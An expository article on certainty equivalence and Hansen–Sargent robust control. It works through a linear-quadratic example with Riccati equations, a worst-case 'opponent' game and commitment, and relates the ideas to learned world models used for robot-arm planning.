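# Certainty equivalence and robust control when a learned agent's model may be wrong

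## The planner, the forecaster and three questions about separating them

Certainty equivalence is a property of some decision problems under uncertainty that lets an agent find its best action by treating its forecasts of unknown quantities as certain. (The "certainty equivalent" of a gamble, the sure sum a person would accept in exchange for it, is a different idea.) Robust control is the design of decision rules that still perform acceptably when the model behind the forecasts is wrong. Both concern an agent with a forecaster, which makes predictions, and a planner, which chooses actions by comparing their predicted results. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil established certainty equivalence in the 1950s, and control theorists and economists have studied its robust counterpart since the 1970s. Most of this theory assumes simple equations. Robots now plan with neural networks that learned to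 predict from video, and it is less clear how much of the theory applies to them.

### A robot arm that forecasts and plans

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a neural network on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm with a two-finger gripper, along with a record of the gripper's movements. Given the current camera image and a proposed movement, the network predicts a long list of numbers that summarises the next image. It predicts a summary because most pixels do not matter. To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in a new place.

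The planner then draws many random sequences of movements. The network forecasts where each sequence leads, one step at a time, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. The planner scores each sequence by how far its predicted end is from the goal photograph, keeps the best few, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this for several rounds. This search is called the cross-entropy method. The arm carries out only the first movement of the best sequence, then the camera takes a new image and the search starts again. Engineers call this loop model-predictive control. Replanning limits the damage from a bad forecast because the agent makes only one movement before forecasting again.

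A network in this role is a world model, which *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defines as a learned model of an environment's dynamics that an agent can run forward to imagine future states and plan. *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that computer-vision researchers often use the term for video generators and judge them by how the pictures look, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers judge a model by whether it improves an agent's performance. Only the reinforcement-learning sense is relevant here.

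*V-JEPA 2* limits each movement the planner can choose to about 13 centimetres, because large movements were uncommon in the network's training data. This handles uncertainty about the network's predictions in the planner, by restricting its choices. The researchers could instead have handled it in the forecaster, by making the network predict worse results for large movements and letting the planner choose among all of them. Whether it matters which approach is used has an exact answer for one class of problems and partial answers elsewhere.

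### The running example

A problem with a single number in place of the camera image is enough to introduce the vocabulary of control:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + uₜ + c εₜ₊₁

Here x is the *state*, everything about the present that affects the future, and u is the *action*. The state could be the gripper's distance from its target, positive on one side and negative on the other. The noise ε is a fresh draw at each step from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and c sets how large the noise is. The equation describes the *dynamics*. If the agent does nothing and there is no noise, the state shrinks by a tenth at every step.

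The *objective* is to make the expected value of the following sum as small as possible:

Σ 0.95ᵗ (xₜ² + uₜ²)

The objective penalizes the agent for being away from zero and for acting. The *discount factor*, 0.95, makes later penalties count for less; a penalty fourteen steps ahead has a little under half the weight of the same penalty today. Because the dynamics are linear, the objective is quadratic and the noise is additive, this is a *linear-quadratic problem*. The numbers come from QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture with code. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* reuses them for an agent that distrusts its model.

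A *decision rule* is a function from what the agent knows to what it does. Suppose the state starts at 10 and there is no noise. If the agent never acts, the total cost is about 434. If it cancels the state at once, with u = −0.9x, the total is 181, with 100 for the state, 81 for the action and nothing afterwards. A gentler rule, u = −0.5x, gives a total of about 147. The *value function* gives the lowest total cost that any rule can achieve from each starting state. It lets a planner look only one step ahead, because the cost of an action is today's cost plus 0.95 times the value of the state it leads to.

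Reinforcement learning uses its own terms and symbols for the same things. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses s for the state, a for the action, π for the decision rule, which it calls a "policy", and γ for the discount factor. Its agent maximises reward, whereas a control engineer's would minimise cost, but the two are equivalent because cost is negative reward.

### What the agent influences and what it only forecasts

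Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, split the state into an *endogenous* part, which responds to the agent's actions, and an *exogenous* part, which the agent can predict but not affect. For example, a firm chooses its stock of machines but has no control over the price of steel. Their *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023) gives a cleaner example, in which an investor's choice of portfolio changes what the investor earns but not the returns of the individual assets. In a control problem, by contrast, the action shifts the average of the next state.

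The forecaster can give the planner the expected price of steel next year as a single number, because the planner's actions don't affect that price. An endogenous quantity, such as the position of the cup, depends on what the planner does next, so the forecaster has to supply a prediction for each action under consideration.

In Hansen and Sargent's arrangement, the planner already knows how its actions affect the system, and only the exogenous part needs forecasting. A world model has no such division because a single network learns from the same videos how objects move by themselves and how they respond to the gripper. When the planner chooses an action, it therefore also chooses which of the network's predictions it will rely on. This can lead to *model exploitation*, in which a planner selects a plan because the model wrongly rates it as good.

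In the running example, the agent influences the state, and the noise is the only thing it forecasts without influencing. As long as the agent trusts the model, its best forecast of every future draw is zero. An agent that suspects an unmodelled push in one direction would forecast a nonzero value.

### Three kinds of ignorance

An agent may know the odds but not the next draw, a situation economists call risk. In the running example, it would know the 0.9, the effect of its action and the size of the noise, and lack only the value of ε.

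The agent may also know the form of the equation but not the numbers in it. The coefficient might be 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95, and the agent has only a limited record from which to estimate it. Small errors in the coefficient lead to larger forecast errors as the planner runs the model forward. From a state of 10, with no action, coefficients of 0.9 and 0.95 give forecasts of 9 and 9.5 after one step, but about 3.5 and 6.0 after ten. Still, more data of the right kind will resolve the uncertainty. This uncertainty is usually called ambiguity, and *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explicitly states the underlying assumption that the true model is in the set being considered.

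*Misspecification* means that this assumption is false. Suppose the motor strains under large commands, so that an action of 5 moves the state by only 3. Then no choice of coefficients makes the linear equation right. With more data, the estimates settle on the best-fitting linear equation, which is still wrong and depends on the actions the agent tried. If it tried only small ones, the equation will fit the data very well, and the error will not show until the planner chooses a large action.

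Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about parameters, which concerns the prior (the agent's beliefs about which values are plausible), from doubt about specification, which concerns the likelihood (the probabilities that the model assigns to observations once its parameters are fixed). A Bayesian who averages over all values of the coefficient has dealt only with doubt about parameters. People also seem to treat the two kinds of doubt differently. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023) measured attitudes to risk, ambiguity and misspecification separately in three groups of experimental subjects, and found that behaviour differed across the three kinds of uncertainty.

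### Measuring the distance between models

An agent that fears misspecification without limit can do nothing, since some conceivable model makes every action a disaster. It needs a way to say which alternatives are close enough to its own model to be worth guarding against. The usual measure is *relative entropy*, which Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment*, describe as an expected log likelihood ratio. For two models p and q of the same set of outcomes it is

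R(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln [p(i) / q(i)]

Suppose that the agent's model q says a grasped cup stays in the gripper with probability 0.9 and slips with probability 0.1. An alternative p doubles the chance of a slip to 0.2. Then

R(p‖q) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

If the alternative triples the chance to 0.3, the result is about 0.154. The figure has a meaning in terms of evidence. If p is true, each grasp adds 0.044 on average to the logarithm of the odds in its favour. Ten grasps shift the odds by a factor of about 1.6, which is next to nothing, and a hundred by a factor of about 85. Models at a small relative entropy from one's own are therefore those that a modest amount of data could not have ruled out. (It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping p and q changes the answer. For the tripled slip rate the swapped figure is 0.116.)

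In the running example, a model that shifts the average of ε from zero to w and leaves its spread unchanged has a relative entropy of w²/2 per step. Such a model can represent more than a constant push, because w may depend on the state. With c = 1, for example, setting w = 0.1x changes the coefficient from 0.9 to 1.0. The relative entropy of this change is only 0.005 per step at a state of 1, which makes it practically undetectable, but it rises to 0.5 at a state of 10, where a few observations would reveal the change.

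Relative entropy is infinite whenever the alternative model gives some probability to an event that the original model rules out, as *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) explains. This makes it awkward to use with a learned model such as the network in *RoboJEPA*, which outputs one predicted future and no probabilities. Taken literally, that output gives the predicted future probability one, so every other model is infinitely far away. Someone has to decide how much noise to assume around the network's predictions before relative entropy can measure doubt about them.

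### The three questions

*Is a point forecast enough for the planner?* *RoboJEPA* supplies a point forecast, which is a single predicted value without probabilities. In the running example, the question is whether the planner needs to know c. From a state of 10 with an action of −5, the forecast for the next state is 4 whatever the noise, but with c = 3 the outcome will fall outside the range from 1 to 7 about a third of the time. Simon and Theil proved that the planner can ignore this spread in linear-quadratic problems, but in some other problems it cannot. If a cup is equally likely to slide left or right, the average forecast puts it in the middle, and a gripper sent there will miss it.

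*If the forecaster alters its forecast out of distrust, can the planner treat the result as an ordinary forecast?* An agent that estimates a coefficient of 0.9 from its data might forecast with 1.0 to be safe. The planner might need to know that the forecast is slanted, if only to avoid adding its own safety margin for the same doubt. Hansen and Sargent showed that in the linear-quadratic case the planning step stays the same as for an ordinary forecast. This is not obvious, because the feared distortion can depend on the state, and the state depends on what the planner does.

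*Can anyone alter the forecast in the right direction without knowing the planner's goal?* An ordinary forecaster doesn't need to know the goal because, as QuantEcon points out, the best forecasts in the linear-quadratic case depend only on the environment, not on the agent's preferences. But a cautious forecaster does need to know it. Suppose the state is 5. If the goal is to reach zero, a cautious forecaster predicts that the state will stay higher than the model implies. If the goal is to reach 10, the same forecaster with the same doubts should predict a lower state than the model implies. Hansen and Sargent's agent adjusts its forecast by imagining an opponent that works against the planner's objective, so the forecast already depends on the goal.

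This is a practical difficulty for a general-purpose world model such as *RoboJEPA*, which learns to predict before anyone has chosen the photograph that defines its task. Even when the planner trusts the model, accurate predictions may not be useful for planning. *AD-WM* (2026), a paper on world models for robot planning, describes a predictor that always predicts no change. When each step moves things only slightly, its average error is tiny, but it gives every plan the same score and so cannot help to choose between them. *AD-WM* addresses this by training the network to register the effects of actions, which does not require knowing the task. Training a forecaster to err on the safe side as well does require knowing or guessing the task, because the task determines which errors are safe.

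## Certainty equivalence in Simon and Theil

Simon's theorem came out of a scheduling problem at a paint factory. In the early years of the Cold War the US Navy paid a group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh to study production planning. Simon, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth worked with the Pittsburgh Plate Glass company, whose manager had to set production each month without knowing how much paint customers would order. According to Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*, a full solution needed the whole probability distribution of future demand, but the factory did not have the data to estimate one, and in 1955 the Institute had no working electronic computer to process it.

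The group got round this by treating every cost as quadratic. Too much stock costs money to store and too little causes back orders and rushed set-ups, so a U-shaped curve is a fair approximation. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, recalled that quadratic costs made the best decision rule linear, and that the rule needed only the expected value of the demand distribution. According to Klein, a clerk with a desk calculator could work out the rule's constants in three hours and apply it in five minutes a month. In a retrospective comparison, not a trial, the group set six years of the factory's actual decisions against those the rule would have made, and estimated that the rule would have saved 8.5% a year. Simon claimed only that the rule was optimal under the simplified assumptions, and at best satisfactory for the real factory.

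Simon published his proof in *Econometrica* in 1956 as *Dynamic Programming Under Uncertainty with a Quadratic Criterion Function*. Henri Theil extended it to problems with several variables, and his 1957 paper, *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, contains the version that economists usually cite.

### What the theorem states

The theorem applies to linear-quadratic problems (quadratic objective, linear dynamics, additive noise) in which the agent's actions do not affect the distribution of the noise. In these problems, the best action today is the one that would be best if every uncertain future quantity were certain to equal its mean given what the agent knows today.

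In the running example the agent has nothing to forecast except noise with a mean of zero, which hides half of the theorem. A small change brings it out. Suppose that the gripper's target sits on a conveyor belt, and let z be the distance the belt moves it in one step:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + uₜ + zₜ₊₁

The arm cannot influence the belt, so z is exogenous. The objective is the same as before. The original example is the special case where z = cε.

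### Step one: plan with the future known

Suppose first that the agent knows every future movement of the belt. Its value function then has the form P x² + 2sₜx + kₜ, where P is a fixed number and sₜ and kₜ depend on the movements still to come. The planner chooses u to minimise today's cost plus the discounted value of the next state:

x² + u² + 0.95 [P(0.9x + u + zₜ₊₁)² + 2sₜ₊₁(0.9x + u + zₜ₊₁) + kₜ₊₁]

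This minimisation again gives a quadratic in x. Barratt and Boyd (2018), in *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs*, prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, convex quadratics remain quadratic when one adds them, substitutes a linear expression into them, averages them, or minimises them over some of their variables. Working back one step in time uses only these operations, so the planner can store the value function as a few coefficients.

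Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives a linear equation:

u + 0.95 P(0.9x + u + zₜ₊₁) + 0.95 sₜ₊₁ = 0

Solving this for u, putting the answer back and collecting the terms in x² gives an equation for P alone, the *Riccati equation*:

P = 1 + 0.7695 P / (1 + 0.95 P)

The 0.7695 is 0.95 × 0.9². Starting from P = 0 and substituting repeatedly gives 1, then 1.395, 1.462, 1.471 and 1.472, where it settles. Each number is the value coefficient for a planner that looks one step further ahead than the last, so a planner in this problem gains almost nothing by looking beyond five steps. The decision rule is

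uₜ = −0.525 xₜ − 0.583 (zₜ₊₁ + 0.356 zₜ₊₂ + 0.127 zₜ₊₃ + …)

Hansen and Sargent call a rule of this form a feedback-feedforward solution. The feedback part corrects the present state, and its coefficient, 0.525, is the *gain*. The feedforward part prepares for the belt's future movements, offsetting about 58% of the next one and about 21% of the one after. The agent begins early because a quadratic cost penalizes one large action more than two small ones.

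### Step two: replace the future by its mean

Now suppose the agent has only a probability distribution for the belt's movements. It must choose u so that the derivative is zero on average. Because the derivative is linear in the unknown quantities, zₜ₊₁ and sₜ₊₁, its average equals its value at their averages. The agent can therefore use the rule from step one, replacing the known values with forecasts. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, traces certainty equivalence to this property, the linear derivative of a quadratic objective.

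The agent will revise its forecasts tomorrow, but the average of tomorrow's forecast is today's forecast, so the prospect of revision does not change today's action. Averaging the value function also brings in the variances of the movements, but they multiply neither x nor u, so they only add to the constant k.

If each movement of the belt averages 0.8 times the one before, the forecasts after a movement of 2 are 1.6, 1.28, 1.02 and so on. Putting these into the rule gives u = −0.525x − 0.653z, where z is the latest movement. When the state x is 10 and z is 2, the action is −6.55, of which −5.25 corrects the present distance and −1.31 offsets the belt's forecast movements.

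### Where each premise enters

The quadratic objective has a linear derivative. If the penalty were on the fourth power of the next state, its average would contain the term 6c²(0.9x + u)², which involves both the noise and the action, so the planner would need to know c. Linear dynamics keep the value function quadratic as the planner works backwards. If the next state depended nonlinearly on u, the value function would no longer be quadratic after one step.

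The agent can ignore the variance of the noise because the noise is assumed not to depend on its actions. If large movements were noisier than small ones, the agent could reduce the noise by moving less, and the best rule would account for this. Barratt and Boyd's result covers some problems of this kind because it allows the coefficients of the dynamics to be random. The value function is still quadratic and the best rule is still easy to compute, but the rule depends on the variances, so these problems are not certainty equivalent.

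Hansen and Sargent's formal statement also requires the noise to be normal, but the derivation above didn't use normality. Noise from a coin toss that adds or subtracts c would lead to the same rule. Normality does simplify forecasting, because it makes the best forecasts linear in the data when the belt's own dynamics are linear. QuantEcon notes that in general the best forecast can be a nonlinear function of the present, even though the planner's response to that forecast is linear.

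The theorem also assumes that nothing limits the action. The lecture notes *Quadratic Criterion / Linear Dynamics* point out that the linear rule for the paint factory may prescribe negative quantities. A cap on the action, such as the 13 centimetres in *V-JEPA 2*, also violates this assumption. Far from the target, the agent can't take the action the linear rule prescribes, the value function is no longer a single quadratic, and the spread of the noise begins to affect the best action. Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, called the theorem's conditions "rather specific" and proved an approximate version for smooth problems that violate them.

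### The running example at different noise levels

When the original noise replaces the belt, the average value of the next state is P(0.9x + u)² + Pc² + d, where d is the constant that the noise adds to the expected total cost. The planner's choice affects only the first term, so the Riccati equation and the gain are the same as without noise. Because the same noise arrives at every step, d = 0.95(Pc² + d), which gives d = 19Pc², or about 28c².

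| Noise size c | Value coefficient P | Gain | Cost constant d | Expected total cost from a state of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.472 | 0.525 | 0 | 147 |
| 0.5 | 1.472 | 0.525 | 7 | 154 |
| 1 | 1.472 | 0.525 | 28 | 175 |
| 3 | 1.472 | 0.525 | 252 | 399 |

QuantEcon computed the solution at 80 noise levels between 0 and 3 and found the same flat gain and rising constant.

A point forecast is therefore enough for choosing the action, because the noise doesn't change the agent's decision rule. But the noise does change the expected cost, so the agent's owner needs to know c when deciding whether to buy a steadier motor or whether the task is worth starting. At c = 1, even an agent that starts exactly on target has an expected cost of 28.

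### Only the first action of the plan

Theil's note concerns only the action in the first period. His later lecture on economic planning, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, makes the reason for this restriction clearer. In the lecture, a planner makes a decision every year without knowing how fast the population will grow. After a year, the planner has seen one growth rate and may have learned something about later ones. The planner should use this information, and so needs a decision rule, which Theil also calls a strategy, rather than a fixed list of decisions. Finding the best strategy is hard in general. Theil explains that in the quadratic case, the planner can solve the problem as if there were no uncertainty, carry out the first year's decision, and do the same again a year later, with the second year now treated as the first.

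In the running example with c = 1, an agent that is in state 10 and treats the future as certain will plan the actions −5.25, −1.97, −0.74 and so on. The first action is optimal, but the second is optimal only if the next state matches the forecast of 3.75. If the next state is 5, the optimal action is −2.62. On average, noise adds about 82 to the loss of an agent that carries out its original plan regardless of what happens, and 28 to the loss of one that replans. An agent that uses certainty equivalence therefore still needs to observe each new state and replan. The robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* replans in the same way, though the theorem does not cover its network or its goal.

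### What economists used it for

Muth, one of the paint-factory group, used the theorem in his account of how firms form expectations. He proposed that these expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and called them "rational". Certainty equivalence made the proposal workable because it reduced what an economist had to model. For example, if a farmer has quadratic costs and must plant before knowing the price, the amount planted depends only on the expected price, so the economist doesn't need to model the farmer's whole distribution of beliefs.

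Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent later made the two steps central to the evaluation of economic policy. They took up Leonid Hurwicz's question, restated by QuantEcon, of what an observer can infer from people's behavior in one environment about how they would have behaved in another. In the conveyor belt example, a statistician who watches the arm for long enough will find that it responds to the belt's latest movement with a coefficient of −0.653. If someone then changes the belt so that each movement averages only 0.5 of the one before, the arm's best response changes to −0.355, and the statistician's precise estimate becomes useless. Lucas criticized the economic models of his day for treating such coefficients as fixed when they were used to predict the effects of new policies.

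By the theorem, the formula from step one, with its 0.525 and 0.583, has not changed, so an analyst who knows it only needs to recompute the forecasts. The coefficient on z in the arm's behaviour depends on the persistence of the belt. Economists call such links cross-equation restrictions and test for them. According to Hansen and Sargent, two of the three examples in Lucas's 1976 critique, and all but one of the papers in the volume he and Sargent edited in 1981, assumed environments in which certainty equivalence holds. These environments were attractive partly because decision rules are easiest to compute in them.

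The formula also shows why a forecaster that trusts its model can work without knowing the planner's goal. The goal affects only the numbers in the formula, and the planner can compute those without knowing how the belt behaves.

### Three ideas with similar names

The theorem so far concerns forecasts of outside events and assumes that the agent can observe the present state exactly. Control engineers more often have only noisy measurements of the state. Their *separation principle* covers this case when the dynamics are linear, the objective is quadratic and the noise is normally distributed. The best controller then consists of a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the state, and a *regulator*, which applies the noise-free decision rule to that estimate.

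Suppose c = 1 and the sensor reports the state with an independent normal error of variance one. The Kalman filter predicts the next state from its last estimate and the action, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference between the sensor's reading and the prediction. Here the fraction settles at 0.597. If the prediction is 4 and the reading is 6, the new estimate is 5.19 and the action is −0.525 × 5.19, or −2.73. The 0.597 depends only on the dynamics and the two kinds of noise, and the 0.525 only on the dynamics and the objective.

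The two calculations stay apart because the agent knows its own actions and can subtract their effects, so no action makes the estimate more or less accurate. The uncertainty about the state adds about 7.9 to the expected total cost, but this is again a constant that the planner cannot influence. The principle would fail if moving the arm gave the camera a better view, since the agent would then have a reason to move in order to see. (The names overlap in practice. Hansen and Sargent use "separation principle" for the forecasting theorem as well.)

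In *plug-in control*, the agent does not know the coefficients of the dynamics, so it estimates them from data and uses the rule that would be best if the estimates were true. Control theorists often call this certainty-equivalent control, but Simon and Theil's theorem does not justify it, because an error in the coefficient 0.9 is not additive noise with a fixed distribution. The error multiplies the state, which depends on the agent's earlier actions. Plug-in control can still work well. An agent that estimates 0.8 will use a gain of 0.451 instead of the optimal 0.525, and without noise its total cost will be only about 1% above the minimum. This result depends on the size of the error in this example and does not follow from the theorem.

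### The agent has to have the right model

Hansen and Sargent describe Simon and Theil's agent as knowing its model up to the draw of the noise. The theorem lets the agent ignore the spread of z because it assumes that the agent has the mean right. If the mean is wrong, the loss can be much larger. Suppose that the belt moves the target by 0.5 at every step, but the agent's model has no belt and so the agent forecasts zero. Setting other noise aside, the state settles at 0.80 and the loss is about 0.82 per step. If the agent knew about the belt, it would add −0.45 to every action, the state would settle at 0.08 and the loss would be about 0.25 per step. The agent's decision rule is the best one for its model in both cases, so nothing in the planning step can make up for the missing belt.

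To protect the agent, the forecaster could assume a little movement just in case. The planner could use the altered forecast without any change, because the formula from step one works for any sequence of numbers. But in this problem, each departure from the best action raises the expected total cost by about 2.4 times the square of the departure, discounted to the present. Ignoring a real, steady movement of 0.5 therefore adds about 9.8 to the total cost, and so does allowing for one that doesn't exist. When errors in either direction raise the cost equally, an agent that trusts its probabilities does best to forecast the mean. A reason to slant the forecast would have to come from doubt about the probabilities themselves, which Simon and Theil's agent does not have.

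## Hansen and Sargent's robust version

Hansen and Sargent's agent doubts its probabilities. It has a single model, the *approximating model*, which it regards as close to the truth but not true. Hansen and Sargent showed that in linear-quadratic problems, the agent can put all of its caution into its forecasts and then plan exactly as Simon and Theil's agent does.

### An opponent who shifts the noise

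The agent finds its rule by imagining an opponent who tampers with the noise. In the running example, the state then follows

xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 xₜ + uₜ + c (εₜ₊₁ + wₜ₊₁)

where w is the amount by which the opponent shifts the mean of ε. The opponent chooses w after seeing the state and wants the agent's cost to be as high as possible. To stop the shifts from growing without limit, the opponent pays a price θ, the *penalty parameter*, for each unit of w². The two players contest the sum

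E Σ 0.95ᵗ [xₜ² + uₜ² − 0.95 θ wₜ₊₁²]

which the agent minimises through u and the opponent maximises through w. This is a zero-sum game, since whatever one player gains the other loses. Hansen and Sargent call it a multiplier problem. A high θ makes tampering expensive and so represents an agent that mostly trusts its model. As θ grows without limit, the shifts shrink to zero and Simon and Theil's problem returns.

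The opponent is only a device for calculation. The QuantEcon lecture *Robustness* warns against seeing the agent as paranoid, since the agent studies the worst case to find a rule that works across a set of models. Giordani and Söderlind (2004), in *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies*, explain how broad the set is. If w is proportional to the state, the model has a wrong coefficient. If w depends on earlier states, the model has missed some persistence in the noise, and if w is a nonlinear function of the state, the true dynamics are nonlinear. One number, θ, covers all of these errors, which is convenient for an agent that cannot list its doubts but awkward for one that distrusts a particular coefficient.

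The factor c in front of w also matters, because the agent guards only against model errors that the noise could hide. When c is zero there is no noise, so any departure from the model would be visible at once and the opponent can do nothing.

Giordani and Söderlind begin with a slightly different game, in which the opponent has a fixed budget for the discounted sum of w² and pays no price. In that version θ is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget, and a smaller θ goes with a larger budget. (Conventions differ between papers. A shift of w has a relative entropy of w²/2, so the price θw² used here amounts to 2θ per unit of relative entropy. Some papers charge θw²/2 instead, and their θ is twice as large for the same degree of distrust.)

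### Solving the game

Suppose that the value function is again a quadratic, Px² plus a constant. Let m = 0.9x + u be the approximating model's forecast of the next state. Leaving out the discount factor and the constants, the opponent chooses w to maximise

P(m + cw)² − θw²

The best choice is w = cPm / (θ − c²P). The opponent pushes the state further from zero, on whichever side the model already expects it to be. Putting this w back into the expression gives D m², where

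D = θP / (θ − c²P)

D is larger than P, so the opponent's presence has the effect of making each unit of squared distance more expensive tomorrow. The agent's remaining problem, choosing u, has the same form as before with D in place of P. The Riccati equation becomes

P = 1 + 0.7695 D / (1 + 0.95 D)

With c = 1 and θ = 5, the two equations converge to P = 1.552 and D = 2.250. The agent's gain is 0.855D / (1 + 0.95D), or 0.613, compared with 0.525 for an agent that trusts the model. The opponent's shift is 0.129x.

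From a state of 10, the robust agent chooses an action of −6.13. Its approximating model predicts a next state of 2.87. The opponent adds 1.29, so under the *worst-case model* the agent expects 4.16.

### How low theta can go

The opponent's problem has a solution only if θ is greater than c²P. Otherwise the extra cost from a shift grows at least as fast as the penalty for it, and the opponent can raise the agent's cost without limit. P depends on θ, so this inequality doesn't give the lower bound on θ directly.

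As θ falls towards c²P, D grows without limit and the gain rises towards 0.9. A gain of 0.9 cancels the whole state at every step, with a cost of x² for the state and 0.81x² for the action, so P approaches 1.81. With c = 1, θ must therefore exceed 1.81.

Planning over a limited number of steps shows what happens when θ is below the bound. With θ = 1.7, the value coefficient is 1 for an agent that counts only the present state, 1.565 if it looks one step further, and 1.769 if it looks two steps further. Because 1.769 exceeds θ, the opponent's best shift at the next step back is infinite. According to Giordani and Söderlind, Hansen and Sargent proved that a threshold of this kind exists in general, and that the expected loss is finite for every θ above it. Choosing among the permitted values is a separate problem of calibration.

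### What the robust rule costs

The robust rule is slightly worse than the ordinary one if the approximating model is true. The table gives the expected total cost of each rule from a state of 10, with c = 1, when the true coefficient on the state differs from the model's 0.9.

| True coefficient | Ordinary rule, gain 0.525 | Robust rule, gain 0.613 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 164 | 169 |
| 0.9 | 175 | 178 |
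| 1.03 | 200 | 196 |
| 1.2 | 268 | 243 |

The third row is close to the worst case for θ = 5, in which a shift of 0.129x raises the coefficient from 0.9 to 1.029. The robust rule performs better than the standard rule when the true coefficient is above about 0.96. Its performance also varies less from row to row, which is what QuantEcon means by a more robust rule. If the model errs in the harmless direction, as in the first row, the robust rule performs worse because it guards against a harmful error that is not present.

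### Why the worst case is not yet a forecast

So far this looks unlike certainty equivalence, because the agent solved a different problem from Simon and Theil's and got a different gain. Simon and Theil's planner needs forecasts of things it cannot influence, but the opponent's shift, 0.129x, depends on the state, which the planner influences. We therefore can't recover the two steps simply by having the forecaster supply the opponent's shifts and the ordinary planner respond to them.

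Ignoring this difficulty gives the wrong answer. If the forecaster gives the planner the worst-case coefficient, 1.029, and the planner finds the best rule for it, the resulting gain is 0.628, higher than the robust 0.613. The planner acts too forcefully because it believes that moving closer to zero today will also make tomorrow's shift smaller.

In the game, a smaller state does lead to a smaller shift, but it also reduces the opponent's penalty, which counts in the agent's favour. Because the opponent has already chosen the shift that maximizes damage minus the penalty, a slight change in the shift alters both by equal amounts. The agent therefore gains nothing at the margin by influencing the opponent, and should treat the shifts as beyond its control.

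### Letting the opponent commit first

Hansen and Sargent make this exact by changing the order of moves. The opponent commits at the start to a complete plan for its shifts. The planner then chooses its actions one at a time, taking that plan as given. Economists call the player who commits first a Stackelberg leader.

The plan cannot refer to the actual state, or the planner could influence it. It refers instead to a copy of the state, which Hansen and Sargent write with a capital letter. In the running example, the copy starts at the same value as the state and follows

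Xₜ₊₁ = 0.9 Xₜ − 0.613 Xₜ + 0.129 Xₜ + εₜ₊₁ = 0.416 Xₜ + εₜ₊₁

while the shift is wₜ₊₁ = 0.129 Xₜ. The same noise hits the copy and the state. The equation for the copy has the robust rule built into it, as a description of what the planner will do, but nothing that the planner actually does can change X. The shift has become exogenous, like the movement of the conveyor belt in the earlier example.

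The planner can now use the formula from Simon and Theil's first step without any alteration:

uₜ = −0.525 xₜ − 0.583 (wₜ₊₁ + 0.356 wₜ₊₂ + 0.127 wₜ₊₃ + …)

It needs forecasts of the shifts, and the forecaster works them out from the law for X. On average X shrinks to 0.416 of its value at each step, so the expected shifts are 0.129X, 0.054X, 0.022X and so on. Their weighted sum in the brackets is 0.152X. Multiplying by 0.583 gives

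uₜ = −0.525 xₜ − 0.088 Xₜ

The last step sets the copy X equal to the original x only after the planner has chosen. The rule then becomes u = −0.613x, which is the robust rule from the game.

From a state of 10, the forecaster predicts shifts of 1.29, 0.54, 0.22 and so on. The planner's action includes −5.25 to correct the current distance, as it always would, and another −0.88 to offset the predicted shifts. The planner never uses θ or any information that the forecasts are pessimistic.

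This also gives the robust agent a Bayesian interpretation, because the robust rule is the best rule under the probability model that includes the exogenous copy. An observer who knew only the agent's rule could take the agent for an ordinary optimiser with odd beliefs. These beliefs differ from simply believing that the coefficient is 1.029, which would have led to a gain of 0.628.

### Why the order of moves does not matter

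Changing the order of moves in Hansen and Sargent's game is legitimate only because neither player gains from moving second. In many games the order decides who wins. For example, if two people each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins when the sides match, whoever moves second can always win.

One step of the running example, starting from a state of 10, shows why. If the opponent has announced a shift of 1.29, the planner's cost is a convex function of u with its minimum at −6.13. If the planner has instead announced −6.13, the opponent's payoff is a concave function of w with its maximum at 1.29, as long as θ exceeds P. Each choice is the best reply to the other, whichever player announces first. Mathematicians call such a pair a saddle point because the cost curves upwards in u and downwards in w.

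The same argument applies to the whole plan. Committing could only hurt the opponent, because it can then no longer respond if the planner does something unexpected. But the planner's best response to the committed shifts is to act as it would have in the original game, so the opponent loses nothing. Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard proved the equivalence for games of this kind in their work on worst-case control.

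In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) treat the problem in continuous time and for more general dynamics. They require the Bellman–Isaacs condition, which holds when the order of the agent's minimisation and the opponent's maximisation doesn't affect the result at any state. (Their agent maximises because they write the problem in terms of reward.) Under this condition, the sequential game and the single-agent problem with an exogenous copy lead to the same behaviour. They remark that some versions of the problem are easier to solve and others easier to interpret. In the running example, the sequential game was easier to solve, taking two short equations, but only the version with commitment shows that the planning step is unchanged.

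### Noise now affects the rule

Simon and Theil's agent had a gain of 0.525 at every noise level. The robust agent's gain depends on the noise level c and on θ only through the ratio c²/θ, so doubling the noise has the same effect on the gain as dividing θ by four. θ is 5 throughout the table.

| Noise size c | Value coefficient P | Gain | Worst-case movement of the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
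| 0 | 1.472 | 0.525 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.490 | 0.544 | 0.029x |
| 1 | 1.552 | 0.613 | 0.129x |
| 1.5 | 1.709 | 0.788 | 0.373x |
| 3 | no solution | no solution | unbounded |

At c = 3, the lowest permissible θ is 1.81 × 9, or about 16.3, so an agent with θ = 5 has no robust rule. Giordani and Söderlind explain that the opponent does the most damage for its budget where the noise is largest, and that the agent has the most to fear where large noise best hides the true parameters.

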